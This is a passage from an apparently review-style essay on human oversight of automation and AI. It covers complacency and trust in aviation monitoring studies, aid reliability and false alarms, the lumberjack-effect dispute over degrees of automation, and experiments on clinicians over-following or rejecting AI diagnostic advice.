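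Complexity here refers to the monitoring task. Bailey and Scerbo did not compare a simple aid with a complex one that did the same job, so their result is evidence against a complex aid only if that aid makes the overseer's monitoring harder.

More reliable automation can be safer even when its overseer is less attentive, because it leaves fewer failures to catch. In an invented example, one monitor misses one malfunction in eight and its overseer catches 80% of those, so together they let 2.5% of malfunctions through. A second monitor misses one in 100 and its much less attentive overseer catches only 30% of those, so together they let 0.7% through. The second overseer is far worse on the third yardstick, but the aircraft is safer. Her poor detection becomes the main concern when the remaining failures are the catastrophic ones, or when everyone assumes that she will catch them.

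### Trust, complacency potential and self-confidence

Bailey also found that participants who reported more trust and confidence in automation, and more frequent use of it, monitored worse overall. The idea that distrustful people make better overseers comes from this finding. In the article's abstract, Bailey and Scerbo claim only that trust rose and monitoring performance fell as reliability increased. Higher reliability could have caused both changes without either one causing the other.

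Other researchers, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, developed a questionnaire to identify people who are complacent by disposition, the Complacency Potential Rating Scale. *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, Gawron's 2019 review of research on complacency, quotes one of the scale's 20 items, that people save time by using a cash machine rather than a bank teller. Agreement with such items shows a general attitude to automation. Someone who agrees with them might still have little trust in a particular engine monitor, especially after seeing it fail.

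The scale does seem to predict how well people monitor. Gawron describes a 2001 NASA study in which 40 undergraduates watched an automated system for failures while they tracked a target and managed fuel. Those who scored above the median on complacency potential were worse at monitoring. DeVries, who co-wrote the NASA study, examined the same traits in a master's thesis, *An Examination of Individual Differences in Monitoring for Automation Failures* (2001), and also concluded that personality influences complacency. The two studies are so similar that they should probably count as one piece of evidence.

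The high scorers also did worse at the manual tracking task. If trust had only shifted their attention from the gauges to the joystick, their tracking should have been better. Perhaps they were less able or less engaged. The other questionnaires in the NASA study give this some support. Complacency potential correlated at 0.60 with proneness to boredom and at 0.71 with "cognitive failure", a measure of everyday lapses such as failing to notice road signs. The scale may therefore pick out absent-minded people as much as trusting ones, and making absent-minded people suspicious of a machine would not necessarily make them attentive.

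Prinzel says that Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman had earlier reported only a modest relationship between complacency potential and poor monitoring. The NASA study also divided people at the median, which treats someone just above it the same as someone at the top of the scale. With 20 people in each group, this can make the groups look more like two distinct types than they are.

Prinzel's own study controlled better for ability. He recruited 30 people, most of them student pilots, who all had scores from earlier experiments on sustained attention. They watched pairs of lines for half an hour and responded when the lines were slightly taller than usual. He then asked how confident they were that they could do the task, which psychologists call self-efficacy, and split them into a more confident and a less confident group. The two groups had performed equally well. A week later they came back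 for the flight simulation, with its automated gauge monitor.

Only the less confident participants became complacent, and only when the monitor's reliability was constant. Prinzel scored detection from 0.5 to 1, with deductions for both misses and false responses, so the more confident group could not have scored higher simply by pressing more keys. That group averaged 0.89 and the less confident group 0.74. If nobody had made a false response, those scores would mean, by the formula in his report, that the groups caught about 78% and 48% of the monitor's failures.

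Prinzel had predicted this because he expected people with low self-confidence to trust the automation more. But he didn't measure their trust, so the study can't confirm that trust explains the result. A confident participant might watch the gauges because she doubts the automation, or because she believes her own watching will make a difference.

The study also let participants hand the tracking task to the automation when the workload was high. Of the less confident participants, 87% did so, while none of the confident ones did. Prinzel reports that the less confident group then monitored significantly better than the confident group. Greater reliance on automation for tracking was associated with better detection of automation failures in another task, presumably because it freed attention for the gauges.

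There is some reason to doubt this reversal. The less confident group scored 0.15 lower overall. If the overall scores give equal weight to high and low workload, that group could have scored higher under high workload only if it scored more than 0.30 lower under low workload, which is a very large gap on a scale with a range of 0.5. Prinzel doesn't report separate detection scores for the two conditions, and each group had only about 15 people.

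Workload also increased reliance in experiments by Victor Riley, which Gawron summarises. Students had to sort characters into letters and numbers while correcting the position of a drifting marker, and could give the sorting to an automated system. About 35% used it under normal conditions and 50% under high workload. They did not use it less after it failed. Riley measured use rather than failure detection, so the experiments don't show whether students who kept using the system missed the failure or noticed it and still found the help worthwhile.

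### Would more distrustful overseers perform better?

More trusting participants missed more failures in Bailey's experiments, but this does not show that reducing trust would improve overseers' performance. Participants brought their trust to the experiment or formed it there, rather than having it randomly assigned, so there are at least two other explanations for the correlation.

Differences in reliability could produce a negative correlation between trust and failure detection even if trust had no effect on detection. Suppose, in a hypothetical experiment, that people with an unreliable monitor rate their trust at 5 out of 10 on average and catch 70% of its failures, while people with a reliable monitor rate their trust at 7 and catch 40%. Trust and detection are uncorrelated within each group. If the groups are the same size and the standard deviations within each are 1 point of trust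 and 15 percentage points of detection, the correlation across all participants is −0.5. An analyst who ignored the two groups would conclude that trust was harmful, although lowering a participant's trust would change nothing. Only a comparison of people who use equally reliable automation avoids this problem.

Such a comparison still can't show whether trust causes people to miss failures, because missing failures can itself increase trust. In the NASA version of the task, a participant who notices both of the monitor's failures in a block sees that it caught 14 of 16 malfunctions, while one who notices neither sees no errors and can reasonably rate it as more trustworthy. Bailey's participants must have based their ratings at least partly on experience, since trust rose with reliability. Researchers could reduce this problem by measuring trust before the first failure and using it to predict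 who notices.

The failure detection score also measures only part of an overseer's performance. A participant who stares at the gauges will catch nearly every failure, but she may let the aircraft drift or the tanks run low. The score doesn't count these lapses or the wrong overrides that a suspicious overseer might make in a task with more ambiguous evidence.

In Prinzel's study, the two groups kept the fuel levels equally well, so the confident participants' better monitoring did not detectably worsen their fuel management. They did rate their workload higher, at 63 out of 100 compared with 58. In the NASA study, participants with low complacency potential did better at both monitoring and tracking. These results suggest that people can monitor well without doing worse at other tasks. They do not show that distrust improves monitoring, because the good monitors may have been more capable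 or more motivated to begin with.

Most of the participants were students or had little flying experience. Even in Prinzel's sample, nobody had more than 110 flight hours, and he called for research on actual pilots. Professionals have habits that students lack, such as checking instruments in a fixed order, and they have far more to lose from a missed failure. But they also spend much more time with automation that almost never fails. In a follow-on experiment by Riley, a third of the pilots kept using the automated system the whole time it was failing, so experience may not solve the problem.

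The evidence for the effects of reliability and task complexity is stronger than the evidence for the effect of trust, because the experimenters controlled reliability and complexity. Constant reliability made participants miss failures when they had other tasks to do, and more demanding displays made monitoring worse. These findings are causal for the simulated tasks, though the size of the effects may differ in a real cockpit.

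To test the effect of distrust directly, an experimenter would give all participants the same automation but lead half of them to expect less of it. The experimenter would then compare the two groups on failures caught, false responses and performance on the other tasks. Making the automation raise more false alarms would be a poor substitute, because it would change the aid as well as people's attitude to it.

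Prinzel told all of his participants that the monitor was not fully reliable and that they had to respond to any malfunction it missed. The less confident participants still became complacent when its reliability was constant. Because everyone got the same warning, the study can't show how much it helped, but it evidently wasn't enough. If competition for attention is the main cause of complacency, relieving an overseer of another task may improve her monitoring more than telling her to be suspicious.

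## Experiments on aid reliability, false alarms and degree of automation

Bailey and Scerbo's participants monitored worst when the automation was almost perfect. Other researchers have studied unreliable aids, asking how often an aid can be wrong before people would do better without it.

### How reliable an aid has to be

In 2007 Christopher Wickens, who took part in much of the research below, and Stephen Dixon combined 35 results from 20 studies of diagnostic aids, which tell an overseer whether something is wrong. They fitted a line relating an aid's reliability, meaning the share of its verdicts that were right, to how much it helped or hurt performance. On that line, an aid made no difference at about 70% reliability. People tended to do better with an aid above that level than with no aid, and worse with one below it. Reliability mattered more when people were busy, presumably because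 they had less time to check.

An ideal user would ignore a bad aid, so people in these studies must have kept using bad ones. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) describes the same pattern: people depend less on an aid as its reliability falls, but may still depend on it when they would do better to ignore it. With a very reliable aid, they do better than they would alone, but not as well as if they depended on it completely.

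That paper puts the threshold at around 75%, so neither figure should be taken as exact. There is also a reason to doubt that one threshold could suit every task. Suppose a person is right with probability *h* when working alone, and follows an aid of accuracy *a* on a share *f* of cases, with no idea which of its answers are right. Then:

accuracy with the aid − accuracy alone = *f*·(*a* − *h*)

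The aid neither helps nor hurts when it is exactly as accurate as the person. Someone who is right 60% of the time gains from a 65% accurate aid, and someone who is right 90% of the time loses from an 85% accurate one. On this reasoning, the 70% figure mostly reflects how hard the tasks in those 20 studies were. The formula leaves out the time an aid saves, which could make even a mediocre aid worthwhile for a busy overseer.

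The FAA, the US aviation regulator, ran a meta-analysis of the reliability research to find an accuracy standard for software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. But the software's accuracy could be very high or very low, depending on how analysts calculated it.

### False alarms, misses and distrust

An alarm can sound when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or stay silent when something is (a miss). Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006), in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, examined an aid that searched for military targets in a drone simulator alongside the participant. They point out that the alarm's threshold, the strength of evidence at which it sounds, affects the balance between the two errors.

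An invented example shows how much the threshold matters. A sensor gives higher readings on average when equipment is faulty, but the readings overlap with those from healthy equipment. In signal detection theory, *d*′ is the gap between the two averages in standard deviations. With a *d*′ of 1.35, a threshold halfway between the averages correctly classifies 75% of readings from faulty equipment and 75% of those from healthy equipment. In this example, 5% of readings come from faulty equipment.

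| Threshold | Faults that set off the alarm | Healthy readings that set it off | Alarms that are real | Silences that hide a fault | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 62% | 7.5% | 0.7% | 41% |
| Halfway | 75% | 25% | 14% | 1.7% | 75% |
| High | 50% | 9% | 23% | 2.8% | 89% |

The same sensor is 41%, 75% or 89% accurate, depending on where the designer sets the alarm threshold. Because the event occurs in only 5% of cases, an alarm that never sounded would be 95% accurate but would miss every event. A reliability figure for a warning of rare events therefore means little without the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

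An overseer with an alarm must decide whether to act when it sounds, which alarm researchers call compliance, and whether to leave the equipment unchecked while it is silent, which they call reliance. This meaning of "reliance" is narrower than the one defined earlier. In the table, an alarm with a low threshold is nearly worthless as a signal to act, but its silence is very dependable. One would expect false alarms to make people slower to act on alarms, and misses to make them watch the equipment more closely during silence.

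Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley tested the effects of misses and false alarms in 2007 with 32 students, who did a tracking task while monitoring a system with help from a diagnostic aid. As one would expect, misses seemed to affect only what people did when the aid was silent. False alarms made people less willing to act on an alarm and also less reliant on the aid's silence. Overall, an aid prone to false alarms hurt their performance more than one prone to misses.

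Distrust most clearly makes an overseer worse when the alarm sounds too readily. The silence of such an alarm is good evidence that all is well, but an overseer who has concluded that the aid is no good will keep checking the gauges anyway, and her other work will suffer. She may also ignore some of the real alarms. With the low threshold in the table, the alarm detects 47 or 48 of the 50 faults in 1,000 readings. If she ignores every second alarm, she attends to only about 24 of those faults.

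She should not necessarily trust the alarm more. At that threshold it sounds 633 times in 1,000 readings, with about 12 false alarms for every real one. An overseer who investigated them all would have time for little else, so ignoring some of them may be sensible. Besides causing distrust, false alarms interrupt even overseers who don't mind them. A higher threshold or a better sensor would help more than telling her to trust the alarm.

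The experiment was also small, and students in a laboratory face few consequences for ignoring a real alarm. Still, it suggests a limit to Bailey's finding. More suspicion should help when the danger is a silent failure, as in his simulator, but it is a poor general policy for overseers whose aids mostly fail by raising false alarms.

### Three aids for the same task

An aid's degree of automation can vary separately from its reliability. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) uses a common division of work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a response and carrying it out. An aid is more automated if it covers later stages or does more within a stage. For example, an alarm that names the problem is more automated than one that only signals trouble, and an aid that also recommends a response is more automated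 than either.

One experiment compared three aids in a simulation of a space capsule's life-support system. The system normally runs by itself. When a valve sticks or a sensor breaks, a master alarm comes on, and participants have to work out the cause and order the right repair. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which they must control the affected subsystem by hand. They also have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears.

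After a training session and a test, the researchers randomly divided the 56 participants, all engineering students, into four groups of 14. One group had no aid. The simplest aid named the fault, the next also listed the actions needed, and the most automated one carried out those actions once the participant had confirmed the diagnosis. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last of five 40-minute blocks, and the aids were available in the middle three. The researchers told participants with an aid that it was imperfect and that they should check each diagnosis, which they could do by clicking to open the relevant readings.

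| | Names the fault | Also lists actions | Also carries them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to correct repair order | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Time oxygen was out of range | 142.5 s | 137.6 s | 103.1 s |
| Followed the one wrong diagnosis | 43% | 50% | 36% |

The aids helped a great deal while they worked. In the first block, when all four groups worked by hand, they diagnosed 81% to 87% of faults correctly. This rose to about 100% in the three groups that then received an aid, and to 91% in the group that continued by hand. Participants with an aid rated their workload lower, especially with the most automated one. They also became better at recording carbon dioxide on time, immediately with the most automated aid and more gradually with the other two.

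The most automated aid was bound to do well at keeping oxygen within range, because it took over part of that work. People also reached a diagnosis faster with it, which is harder to explain because all three aids gave the same diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues conclude that people accepted the diagnosis more quickly when the aid would also do the rest of the work.

Manzey and colleagues found that some of this speed came from skipped checks. Verifying a simple fault took two readings, while the most complex faults also required participants to intervene in the system twice and observe the results. Across the three groups, participants completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for simple faults and 91.1% for the most complex. The decline was steepest with the most automated aid, whose users opened the readings but tended to skip the interventions. For simpler faults, the three groups checked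 equally well. So a harder task or a more automated aid seems tolerable alone, but the combination led people to skip checks. They suggest that participants who never had to operate the controls after a diagnosis got out of the habit of using them to check it.

The last block tested how people performed without the aid. No group had become worse at diagnosing faults since the first block, and the groups were generally quicker at it. Users of the two simpler aids had also become better at stabilising the oxygen, while users of the most automated aid had become slightly worse. This fits Bainbridge's argument well, because people became worse at the one task that the aid had done for them. But Manzey and colleagues call the evidence weak, and they tested the difference by combining the two groups with simpler aids. Participants had also used an aid for only two hours, which is very little time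 to lose a skill.

### The wrong diagnosis

The aid gave a wrong diagnosis near the end of the fourth block, after 18 correct ones. Of the 42 participants with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 participants without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault.

The three yardsticks give very different results for this group. Over the 19 faults, the aid was right 95% of the time, people without it about 91%, and people with it about 98%, which counts as both augmentation and synergy. But on the one fault where the aid was wrong, people with it were right 57% of the time, compared with 93% for people without it.

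Users of the most automated aid followed its wrong diagnosis least often, the opposite of what Manzey and colleagues had expected, but the differences between the aids could easily be due to chance. With 14 people per group, the true rate for the most automated aid could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 61%. The experiment is good evidence that all three aids caused automation bias, but it was too small to show that the degree of automation makes no difference.

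Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots in a simulator one of two aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft. One aid said whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and the other also recommended what to do. Both aids helped when they were right. When the aids were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and wrong information did more damage when it came with a recommendation. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found much the same in a military command task.

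Of the 18 participants who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Only the other seven fit the usual explanation of such errors, which is that people didn't check. People who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, as though something had puzzled them, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace.

In a second experiment, with 88 students and only the most automated aid, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a participant had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what they had seen. Eleven participants accepted it, five of them after checking everything. Four of those five could not correctly report what they had looked at. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it was actually much lower. Manzey and colleagues call this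 "looking but not seeing". The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that auditing oversight by logging which screens people opened can miss this problem.

The same experiment also comes closer than Bailey's correlations to a test of whether distrust helps, because the researchers chose at random which participants would meet a wrong diagnosis at the start. Two of the 44 participants who met this early error followed the wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. Whether the aid gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in between made no clear difference.

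In the groups with the longer session, the early failure sharply lowered trust in the aid. It also led people to check 97.4% of the necessary readings instead of 92.0%, without taking detectably longer. Their trust slowly recovered as the aid kept getting things right, but they went on checking just as thoroughly.

This is a reason to doubt that low trust itself kept them careful. They may have learned what a wrong diagnosis looks like, or formed a habit. Manzey and colleagues report no comparison of how often the two groups rejected correct diagnoses, so we don't know whether the extra caution led to more of these mistakes. It probably caused few here, because anyone who checked the readings properly could tell whether the diagnosis was right. With more ambiguous evidence, an early failure might produce the needless overrides that distrust is supposed to cause.

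### Does more automation make failures worse?

Experiments like these led to a general claim that its proponents call the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. As *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) describes it, the more of a task an aid takes over, the better people perform and the lower their workload while the aid works, but the worse they perform when it fails. The proposed reason is that people with a more automated aid know less about what the system is doing, which is called a loss of situation awareness.

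The main support is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Manzey of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the aids within each experiment by degree of automation and ranked the results, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then calculated a rank correlation for each experiment and averaged the correlations. A correlation of +1 means that the measure rose with every step in automation, and −1 means that it fell with every step.

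| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the aid works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the aid breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages have the predicted sign. The benefit while the aid works is the best supported, as it has the most experiments and the largest correlation. The harm after a breakdown appeared in five of nine experiments. For situation awareness, five experiments found a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

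Using ranks also hides how large the effects were. Manzey and colleagues described their participants' loss of manual skill as weak, but it entered the meta-analysis as a correlation of −0.82, because a small significant difference counts as much as a large one. These correlations show how consistently performance changed with automation, but a designer can't use them to predict how many more failures to expect.

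The 2014 paper also makes a more specific claim, which has had some influence on design advice, that the damage seems greatest when automation goes from analysing information to choosing the action. This is plausible, since people who still choose the action have to keep thinking about the system, but the statistical evidence is very weak. Among the experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the average correlation for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of them measured it, and both came from Manzey's own laboratory.

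An aid can fail by ceasing to work, so that people must do the job by hand, or by giving wrong advice. The correlation of −0.34 concerns aids that stop working. For wrong advice, Manzey and colleagues found no effect of the degree of automation, while Sarter and Schroeder did. An overseer of an AI system that gives fluent answers is much more likely to face wrong advice than a system that stops working.

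### The dispute over complex work

Most participants in those 18 experiments were students who had just learned a simplified task. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study control rooms, doubted that such data could guide the design of complex workplaces. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they asked why design guidance still relied on a model of questionable predictive value.

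*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews, who carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The experiment compared manual work with three degrees of automation in a computerised procedure system. Situation awareness rose as automation increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The study did not find the expected changes in workload or in performance during a failure.

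Wickens and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test, and gave five reasons.

Their most important objection is that the simulated fault was in the plant, whereas the lumberjack effect is about faults in the aid, such as a procedure system that goes down or recommends a wrong step. In the simulator, a pressure relief valve failed to close while the procedure system kept working. A working aid might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve, and a more automated one might help more.

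This objection seems right, but the result is still useful because real operators mostly deal with plant faults while their aids are working. Jamieson and Skraaning saw no sign that crews were slower to notice a stuck valve when a computer ran the procedure, which had been a reasonable fear.

The second objection is to the measure of situation awareness, which was based on operators' answers about how important various plant parameters were at a given moment. Wickens and colleagues argue that an operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, and that a well-trained operator could answer such questions from general knowledge. If so, the reported rise in awareness shows only that crews with more automation had a better sense of what to look at, not that they knew more about the state of the plant.

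Third, the operators reported feeling more "out of the loop" as automation increased, as the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not suffered. Wickens and colleagues consider this a bias against inconvenient data. The ratings deserve attention because they come from professionals who know the work. But people can feel out of the loop and still perform well, and the two sides disagree about performance.

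Fourth, the study had only eight crews in each condition, so it may have been too small to detect a real loss. If a comparison rests on eight crews, each working under both conditions, there is an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is large, about 1.2 standard deviations. The lack of a significant difference in failure performance therefore doesn't rule out a moderate one. This objection applies less to the finding on situation awareness, where the study did detect a difference, in the unexpected direction.

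Finally, the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off with performance during failures. This matters less than it may seem, because the lumberjack effect includes a separate prediction about failures that can be tested without routine data.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded to each of the five objections and stood by their sceptical conclusion. They also accused their critics of misrepresenting the study on one point. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, because Wickens and colleagues had not claimed that the effect holds in real control rooms. They called that an open question and asked for more studies of the same kind.

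These studies don't settle the matter, because the laboratory studies that include aids that break down or give wrong advice had hardly any expert participants, and the aid in the nuclear study never failed. The nuclear study did test experts on a realistic plant, and it suggests that professionals can use a highly automated aid that works properly and still keep track of the plant, at least during a simulator session. None of these studies measured whether they would cope if the aid recommended a wrong step. Wrong advice misled the pilots in Sarter and Schroeder's study, who were also experts, though nuclear operators might be protected by knowing what to expect from a plant.

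Researchers have since turned to debating what should count as an automation failure, which is sensible because the earlier dispute centred on the stuck valve. In 2024, Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a classification of failure mechanisms, which drew 15 commentaries.

A more recent nuclear experiment is relevant to the workload half of the claim. In *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Operation* (2025), Schreck, Matthews and colleagues had students follow an emergency procedure at two levels of automation. At the lower level, the system acted only when the operator told it to. At the higher level, it acted by itself unless particular circumstances arose, and the operator could intervene.

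More automation did not reduce workload. Participants rated their workload at 25 out of 100 with the higher level of automation and 22 with the lower, a difference that chance could explain. They felt significantly more time pressure with the higher level (28 compared with 19), perhaps because the system set the pace. Yet they responded faster to a secondary task, in 10.1 seconds instead of 12.5, which suggests that they had some attention to spare. The study measured workload, trust and performance on the secondary task, but not what happened when the automation failed. Its participants were novices who worked alone, so, like the older laboratory work, it did not test the licensed crews that Jamieson and Skraaning wanted researchers to study.

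## Experiments on case-by-case advice from AI

In Manzey and colleagues' space-capsule simulation, most participants who had an aid received only one wrong diagnosis from it. Experiments on case-by-case advice give each participant dozens of cases, so researchers can count how often people follow wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

In these experiments, each person usually judges a set of cases both without AI and with it. The researchers know the right answers and choose an AI, real or simulated, that is wrong on some of the cases. They count the right answers that people abandon after wrong advice and the wrong answers that people correct after right advice. In the earlier notation, the first count gives 1 − *k* and the second gives *s*.

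Some researchers ask for an unaided answer just before they show the advice, which makes people examine the case first. Others hold the unaided and aided rounds a few weeks apart. This is closer to how people use software that shows its output straight away, but people don't always give the same answer twice, even without AI, so some differences between the rounds may not be due to the advice.

### Right answers abandoned

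In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years' experience, to estimate what share of the cells in images of tissue were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can give a false negative if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts assessed 20 images by eye, then assessed the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

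The AI was a real cell detector that the researchers had trained on only one of the study's three image collections. It was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

The AI's advice reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. To measure automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 advised estimates, the expert switched to the AI's side of that threshold. The switch was right 29 times and wrong 38 times, and the paper's 7% rate of automation bias is the 38 wrong switches as a share of all 560 estimates.

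The AI brought estimates closer to the truth on average, but more of the answers it reversed went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. This can happen because an expert who moves from 60% to 50% when the truth is 45% reduces her error without changing her answer, while a small move from 23% to 27% can cross the threshold and make a right answer wrong.

The 7% is hard to compare with other catch rates, because the 560 estimates include all those where the AI was right. If the AI had put five of the 20 images on the wrong side of the threshold, only 140 estimates would have come with wrong advice, and the 38 reversals would be 27% of them. But some of the 38 may have had nothing to do with the AI, since an expert who says 23% one week may well say 27% two weeks later. The experiment didn't include a second round without AI, which would have shown how many reversals to expect anyway.

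The countdown did not make automation bias more frequent, with 19 cases in each condition. The mistakes were larger under time pressure, with a mean error of 27.8 points instead of 19.4. But estimates varied so much within each group of 19 that the difference is only about 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Rosbach and colleagues present the difference as descriptive and did not test it.

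There is better evidence that hurried experts relied more on the AI. A common measure of reliance on numerical advice is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who first says 20%, sees 40% and settles on 30% gives the advice a weight of 0.5. On a variant of this measure, the experts averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. But the variant counts any change between the two rounds as partial movement towards the AI, so the difference may arise because hurried estimates vary more.

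In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors stop trusting AI advice that doesn't match what happens to their patients. They ran two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, decided whether to give each one a new drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive.

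The labels had no bearing on whether patients recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues counted the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct rating.

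| | "Highly sensitive" | "Less sensitive" | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians treated patients according to the label and still believed it after 60 outcomes. With the working drug, they left 44% of the "less sensitive" patients untreated. At these recovery rates, that would mean about 22 fewer recoveries per 100 such patients than if all of them had received the drug.

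Following the label also limited what the physicians could learn. In the second experiment, they each left, on average, only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had little chance to notice that untreated patients recovered just as often.

The ratings may overstate how effective the physicians thought the useless drug was. The two highest, 69.5 and 67.6, are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Some physicians may have reported that percentage rather than their estimate of the drug's effect. But this can't explain the gap of about 20 points in ratings between the two labels, because treated patients recovered equally often under both.

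Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to a classification may be sensible for someone who knows nothing about the disease or the drug. They did not tell the physicians whether anyone had tested the AI. They also had no comparison group that received labels from a human expert, and they had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public without attributing the labels to an AI. The experiments show that physicians are slow to abandon a wrong label, but not that they are slower because it comes from an AI.

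### Right advice refused

Clinicians who write down their own diagnosis first tend to make the opposite mistake. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) combined six experiments with more than 300 medical professionals. Radiologists classified knee injuries on MRI scans, orthopaedic specialists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays, and other participants read heart traces or judged videos from three kinds of endoscopy. Everyone gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, then gave a final one. The AI was right about 80% of the time in most of the experiments.

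The abstract gives the rise in accuracy as 2 percentage points, but the pooled estimate in the results is 3.5. The gain ranged from about 1 point for the knee scans to 9 for the spinal X-rays. In two of the settings, accuracy rose even though the AI was less accurate than the average participant, so people must have been somewhat selective about when to follow it.

When the AI disagreed with them, participants kept their own answer 72% of the time. By a rough calculation from the pooled odds ratios, they corrected only about a third of their wrong answers when the AI was right, and kept about five in six of their right answers when it was wrong. They were fairly similar to the distrustful overseer in the earlier invented example.

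They lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. Suppose a clinician working alone is right in 75% of cases, the AI is right in 80%, and their errors are independent. In 20% of cases she is wrong and the AI is right, and at these rates she rejects the correct advice in two-thirds of those, or 13% of all cases. In 15% of cases she is right and the AI is wrong, and she accepts the wrong advice in one-sixth of those, or 2.5% of all cases.

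Cabitza and colleagues also report that "appropriate reliance" was 28%, which they classify as poor. The measure is unusually strict, so this doesn't mean that clinicians misused the AI nearly three-quarters of the time. When a clinician and the AI are both right from the start, the case counts as appropriate reliance only if the clinician's confidence goes up. The clinician in the example would be in that position in 60% of cases. If her confidence never changed, she would score only 35% even if she settled every disagreement correctly. The separate counts of refused and accepted advice are more informative.

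The design probably contributed to the result, because people may be reluctant to change an answer they have just recorded. The pattern was absent in the X-ray experiment, which had only seven participants and 12 images, and strongest among the knee radiologists. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026), which comes from the same research group and seems to draw on much of the same data, estimates that the odds of those radiologists keeping a wrong answer were about seven times the odds of their correcting it. This would help explain why the AI barely improved their accuracy.

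*Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review, found 18 studies in which between 64% and 86% of respondents agreed that physicians who disagreed with an AI would go with their own judgement or ask a senior colleague. These results show what doctors say they would do, but the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments mostly did what the AI's labels implied.

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey studied this reluctance by asking people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do on their course. Participants could tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's, often their own. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the person.

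In 2018, however, the same three researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that people gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, which they called "algorithm appreciation". Rosbach and colleagues calculate that people in that work moved about 45% of the way towards the advice on average, while people typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice in general.

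The two findings are compatible, because Dietvorst's participants reacted to errors they had seen, while most of Logg's had not seen the algorithm fail. Dietvorst also measured whether people chose to use a model at all, and Logg measured how far they moved towards one piece of advice.

The 30% figure also suggests that the clinicians may have been holding on to their own first answers, as people do whoever gives the advice. A radiologist who ignores correct advice from an AI may therefore have nothing against algorithms. If so, reassuring her about AI may do little, and it would be better to show her why her first answer was wrong.

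### Good AI without better results

Over-reliance and under-reliance can leave average accuracy unchanged even when the AI is good. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied this in an experiment that varied whether professional radiologists saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information about the patient that the AI did not have.

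The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the AI predictions did not. Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' judgements with the ones they would have made if they had combined the evidence correctly. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own information. They also showed the correlation neglect described earlier, treating the two as statistically independent although both came partly from the same image.

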